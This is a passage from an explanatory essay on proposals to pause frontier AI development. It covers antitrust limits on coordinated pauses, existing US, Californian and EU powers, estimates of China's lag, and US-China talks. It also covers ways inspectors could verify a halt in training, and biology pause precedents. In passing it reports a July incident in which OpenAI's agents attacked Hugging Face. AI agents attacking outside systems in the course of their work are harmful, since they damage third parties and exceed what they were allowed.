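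Google must have been training those models well before Anthropic's delay, so the delay does not explain their release. If Anthropic loses customers because of the delay, this will probably become clear only when the postponed model would have been ready, and pretraining alone can take months. Even then, it will be hard to separate the effect of a six-week delay from the effects of differences in price, quality and computing power.

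### Rules that suit the companies proposing them

Some critics think the calls for regulation are a way to keep competitors out. Like David Sacks, Tech Trenches points out that a rich company can bear the overhead of regulation more easily than a poor one, and Anthropic had just raised $81 billion. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes readings of Amodei's September essay that range from marketing before a share sale to a proposal that doesn't go nearly far enough. Alberto himself chooses to take Amodei's worries at face value.

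The timing of Amodei's essays doesn't settle the question. Tech Trenches notes that the September essay came 10 days before a new Claude model, and the November essay 11 days after the flotation. But Anthropic had so many launches and financial announcements that autumn that almost any date would have looked suspicious. Of the 91 days from September to November, 70 fell within 11 days of the September launch, the prospectus, the November launch or the flotation.

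A selfish company and a public-spirited one would also have the same reason to ask for a binding rule. In the invented example, a fine large enough to make both companies pause raises each one's result from $4 billion to $7 billion. Elm would support the fine if it cared about catastrophe, and might support it just to stop Fir from taking its customers. We therefore can't infer much about a company's motives from its support for a rule.

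The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico reported on in October, would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only if the department could show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. July's attack on Hugging Face would probably not have met that standard. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. In his November essay, Amodei instead asks for broader blocking powers and would let states go further in most areas.

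Tech Trenches thinks the draft is a better guide to what Anthropic wants, because the company wrote it for legislators and it became public through a leak. That is plausible, but the company may have asked for less because it thought Congress would reject more, or it may have changed its mind. Two days after the full draft surfaced, an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise the part about state law. The November essay cited no bill text, sponsor or committee for its 60-to-90-day wait, so it is hard to tell how far Anthropic would push for that rule.

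## Can rivals and governments be held to a pause?

In the invented example, a large enough fine makes both Elm and Fir pause, but someone needs the legal authority to impose it. A national government's authority mostly ends at its border, so a Chinese competitor could ignore an American fine. Even if the American and Chinese governments reached an agreement, a smuggler with a large stock of chips could ignore it.

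### Agreements between companies

Instead of relying on the fine, Elm and Fir could sign a contract to stop together, but that contract might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between two competitors to hold back their best products is very similar to an agreement to limit supply. A company can be criminally fined up to $100 million, its executives can go to prison, and customers who sue successfully can collect three times their losses.

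Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that nobody can defend such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

Agreeing to pause carries more antitrust risk than agreeing on how to test a model, because courts usually weigh the benefits of a shared technical standard against the harm to competition. This risk is a problem for Alaga and Schuett's pausing agreement and for Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on perplexity limits. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), people at the frontier companies worry that working together will attract antitrust investigators, and Anthropic has asked regulators to say which kinds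 of safety coordination they would permit. OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first and to help it instead, which would surely interest antitrust officials.

Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express reports that he wants an antitrust waiver for companies in democratic countries. The Justice Department can already tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to sue over a particular plan. But a customer or a state could still sue, so a waiver passed by Congress would be much safer for the companies.

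Critics would see the waiver as permission to form a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* already makes that charge against pacing. Congress could reduce the danger by limiting the waiver to published safety conditions, excluding agreements on prices or customers, and setting an expiry date. Companies don't need a waiver to pause alone or to lobby jointly for a law, so the executives who endorsed Amodei's essay took little legal risk.

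### What governments can already stop

Auditors with access similar to an employee's could tell each company whether the others were keeping a promise. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But bank supervisors work for an agency that can give the bank orders, while evaluators at an AI company are there at the company's invitation. Some also depend on the company for money. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it.

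AI Futures Project thinks the US government could make American companies slow down today with very little preparation, although an agency with the power to compel audits might need an act of Congress. Existing laws give governments more control over releases than over training:

| Power | In force? | Can it stop a release? | Can it stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Yes | Yes, as in June 2026 | Not directly |
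| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, within the EU | No |
| The federal law Amodei wants | No | Yes | Yes |

The American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June and then restricted OpenAI's, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. For Anthropic, it used export controls, which limit the transfer of technology to foreigners, including foreign employees in American offices. A company that trains a model in the United States for its own use exports nothing, so officials would have to stretch the law to stop the training run, perhaps by requiring licences for the company's foreign researchers.

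Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only for breaches of the law's publication and reporting rules. The European Commission's power to withdraw a model doesn't extend to training, because the AI Act generally excludes research and development done before a model goes on sale. Developers have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, so the Commission may know about a training run it has no power to stop.

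Anyone who wanted to halt a frontier run today would therefore need either a new law or the company's consent.

### How long could the United States stop alone?

A new law would bind only companies within its reach. If American companies stopped training and Chinese companies didn't, China would eventually draw level, and estimates of how soon vary:

| Estimate | China's lag | Longest American halt before China draws level |
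|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, if China keeps its present speed | 4 to 8 months | 4 to 8 months |
| AI Futures Project, if China has less to copy | 4 to 8 months | About a year |
| Amodei, if China keeps its present speed | 6 to 12 months | 6 to 12 months |
| ChinaTalk, if China keeps its present speed | 7 to 9 months | 7 to 9 months |

A cautious government would resume training before it lost its lead. If it wanted to keep a three-month lead, it could pause for only one month under the lowest estimate of its lead, or nine months under the highest.

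The second row is longer because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. If Chinese companies took a year to make the progress they now make in four to eight months, they would be advancing at a third to two-thirds of their present speed.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese AI companies to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. It starts with an average lag of seven months between public releases and adds two months for models that American companies have not released. It also cites an estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead. Distillation seems to close about half of that gap. Chinese companies can also wait for training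 data to get cheaper, and some may benefit from stolen secrets.

The full year may be optimistic, though. A halt in training would leave the newest American models on sale, and Chinese companies could keep copying them until they had nearly caught up. Losing American help would slow them most when they tried to go further.

The argument works better for a slowdown. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three:

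13 ÷ log₂ 16 = 13 ÷ 4 ≈ 3.3 months

An American company that gave up half of its research computing would lose about three months of its lead, or somewhat less because its slower progress would also slow its imitators. By the same arithmetic, the loss would be about 11 months if the AI Futures Project's minimum shares reduced the computing power used for capabilities from 50 percent to 5 percent. But according to ChinaTalk, restrictions of this general kind would probably shrink the United States' lead without eliminating it.

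American companies are also trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence shows that new protections have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the protections last, China's lag should grow, and a pause would do less to slow China down because Chinese companies would already be copying less.

Stopping could even protect America's lead if companies used the time to improve security. AI Futures Project points out that American companies can't yet keep out a determined government, so if they race to build a superhuman model, China may steal it soon afterwards.

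All these estimates leave room for a six-week delay like Anthropic's or a wait of 60 to 90 days. The year-long pause in Gan's calculations would use up all or most of the lead, and a longer pause would require China to stop as well.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The main difference is that the White House uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

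The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

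The published terms contain no limit on training and no inspections. Amodei has suggested four levels of coordination with China, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The two governments have not announced even the first level. But an exchange of testing methods would be useful preparation, because a shared threshold would need shared tests. An incident channel might also have helped in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The leaders expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

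Mistrust over chips could keep the talks from going further. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, had already described Amodei's September essay as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

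The New Indian Express sees a tension in that essay, because Amodei wants the United States to slow down while it widens its lead through chip controls. The newspaper describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a leader and a laggard each decide whether to race. In one outcome, both want to pause but each fears the other will cheat. In a worse one, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. According to the newspaper, the laggard in the model stops sprinting when it fears a catastrophe more, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have that effect. If so, evidence about incidents might do more to bring China into a pause than another export rule would.

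### How inspectors would check a pause

China and the United States would each want proof that the other had stopped. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one running existing models for customers. The New Indian Express compares this problem with the nuclear test ban of 1963, which covered tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Governments would need a way to detect AI training before they could ban it with any confidence.

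The first step would be to register chips. This is best done when they leave the factory, because a handful of plants make nearly all the advanced ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues would record each chip's owners from then on and require sellers to check who their customers are. Barnett would also have new chips report their location and stop working if they couldn't. These measures wouldn't cover chips already in use, and smuggling would make the ownership records less accurate.

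Inspectors would then visit the declared data centres, count the chips and compare them with the register. Satellite images, electricity use and purchase records could help show whether an operator had moved chips elsewhere. Governments may refuse to let foreigners into military sites, although the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties.

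Next, inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing. When thousands of chips train one large model, they constantly exchange updates to its weights. Answering a customer's question takes only a few chips and usually produces a small amount of text. Devices on the network cables could detect this difference in traffic without reading customers' messages. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot, because the model spends much of the time attempting tasks, which looks like ordinary use. Inspectors would have to make sure that nobody used the results to change the weights.

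They could also ask the operator to log every job, then rerun a random sample on the approved model and see whether the answers matched. If 1 percent of the logged jobs were false, the chance that a sample of 500 would include none of them is:

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7 percent

An operator could still leave a job out of the log, so inspectors would have to compare the logged work with the amount the chips could have done. Barnett warns that nobody has yet built monitoring equipment that can resist tampering by a government. If the two sides didn't trust the equipment, they might have to switch their chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm it. The AI Futures Project thinks a sudden international pause could require this for most chips. Customers would then lose access to existing models too.

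The last problem is computing power that nobody declared. Suppose a secret group has 1,000 chips, worth about $30 million at 2025 prices. If each performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and the group gets 40 percent of that speed, it would reach the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty in a month:

10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 29 days

The same group would need 79 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly Sacks's figure for today's leading models. A higher compute threshold is therefore much easier to enforce at first. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, within five years the group could match today's leading models with about four months of training.

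Inspectors need time to notice a violation, and governments need time to respond. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed for this by aiming to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. An AI agreement could use a similar margin, but setting it would require estimating how long a violator would take to build something dangerous, and nobody can estimate that with much confidence.

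### What a staged pause and a moratorium have to verify

A staged pause needs fewer inspections than a moratorium, but some of them would reveal more sensitive information:

| What the other side needs to know | Staged pause | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the halt should begin | Test results from each country's best models | Nothing, because it begins at once |
| Whether training has stopped | Checks at the largest data centres, for weeks or months | Checks at all but the smallest clusters, for years or decades |
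| What has happened to a dangerous model | That nobody is using or copying it | Nothing, if training stopped in time |
| Whether research continues | Little, if the pause is short | That nobody is developing more efficient training methods |
| Whether work may resume | That the other side's safeguards meet the standard | That experts and governments agree it is safe |

American and Chinese officials would have to believe test results from each other's companies before they could agree that a threshold had been reached. Each government would probably want its own testers to examine the other country's best unreleased models. A government might allow foreign inspectors to count its chips long before it allowed them to examine its companies' unreleased models.

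A staged pause also begins with a dangerous model that somebody has to guard, and deleting it might not reassure a rival. Barnett points out that training normally leaves copies on many chips, and that someone might even be able to recover the weights from signals the hardware gives off. Recovery would be easier for the developer than for any outsider.

A staged pause is much easier to verify inside one country than between rivals, because embedded auditors can see the model and a court can punish the company. Between rivals, a moratorium has the advantage that inspectors mostly need to establish that nobody is training anything large, but they would have to keep checking for decades, at many more sites.

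### How governments could lose the option

Some countries would stay outside any agreement. Barnett thinks the United States and China could deal with a few of them through diplomatic and economic pressure, or in an extreme case by threatening force. This depends on those countries having few chips and on most governments following one of the two powers. Most AI chips are still in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing quickly. A government that expected a ban might stockpile chips before the ban began.

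In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges how easily they could undo each one. A government that refuses inspections can change its mind, and Congress can resist company lobbying. Chips would be difficult to find after they had spread around the world. Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse the discovery of a better algorithm or the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

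Several of these changes would make one another worse. Companies and academics are publishing ways to train a model across distant groups of chips. If these methods become good enough, someone could combine many clusters that are each too small to attract inspectors. Governments could respond by registering smaller clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Both would be more intrusive, and a country that had reluctantly accepted the original inspections might reject these measures.

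The politics could get harder too. As people come to rely on AI at work and at home, a halt will seem more disruptive, and AI companies will have more money to lobby against it. A war between the United States and China would end the talks and give both sides a reason to speed up.

Barnett doesn't say when the option will disappear, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or what the next model will be able to do. The paper recommends that governments act early, with measures that wouldn't stop any training. They would track chips, keep chipmaking in a few places, develop monitoring equipment, require companies to report capabilities and incidents, and begin sharing information with rivals.

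Supporters of a staged pause can accept that whole list, since a threshold is useless if governments can't enforce it. The argument also matters for where they set the threshold, because a pause that starts only after a model has become catastrophically dangerous comes after one of the events that Barnett thinks are almost impossible to reverse.

The preparations also have drawbacks. Barnett suggests selling fewer chips to small buyers and having them rent computing power from large data centres instead. That would make inspection easier, but small companies would then depend on a few cloud providers, some of which are their competitors. Export controls keep chips where inspectors can find them, but they antagonise the country whose consent matters most.

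### Two pauses in biology

Biologists have twice stopped dangerous research in ways that resemble these proposals. The halt on recombinant DNA work, which the Future of Life Institute cited in 2023, began in July 1974, when American scientists led by Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. No law required anyone to stop, but laboratories appear to have complied.

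The halt lasted about seven months, until scientists at the Asilomar conference in February 1975 agreed on stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued formal guidelines the following year.

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for certain gain-of-function studies, in which researchers give a pathogen new abilities in order to study it. The pause covered work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air among mammals. About 20 projects had to stop, though officials later exempted roughly half. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a procedure for reviewing such projects before funding them.

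Both pauses ended when rules were ready, and ending them did not require proof that the research was safe. In the second, the government took more than three years to settle the rules for a few dozen scientists at most, which shows how slowly a government can work.

Neither pause tested whether rivals would comply when they had a strong reason to cheat. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, but secretly built a huge weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. Berg's request had no effect on that programme. The 2014 pause didn't cover privately funded research and couldn't bind other countries.

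The commercial stakes were also much smaller. Genentech, the first major company built on recombinant DNA, was founded in 1976, after the halt had ended. The biologists who stopped in 1974 risked publishing a few months late, whereas an AI company that stops alone could lose billions of dollars in sales. In 2014, officials could stop the work by withholding grants, but frontier AI companies don't need grants because investors and customers fund them.
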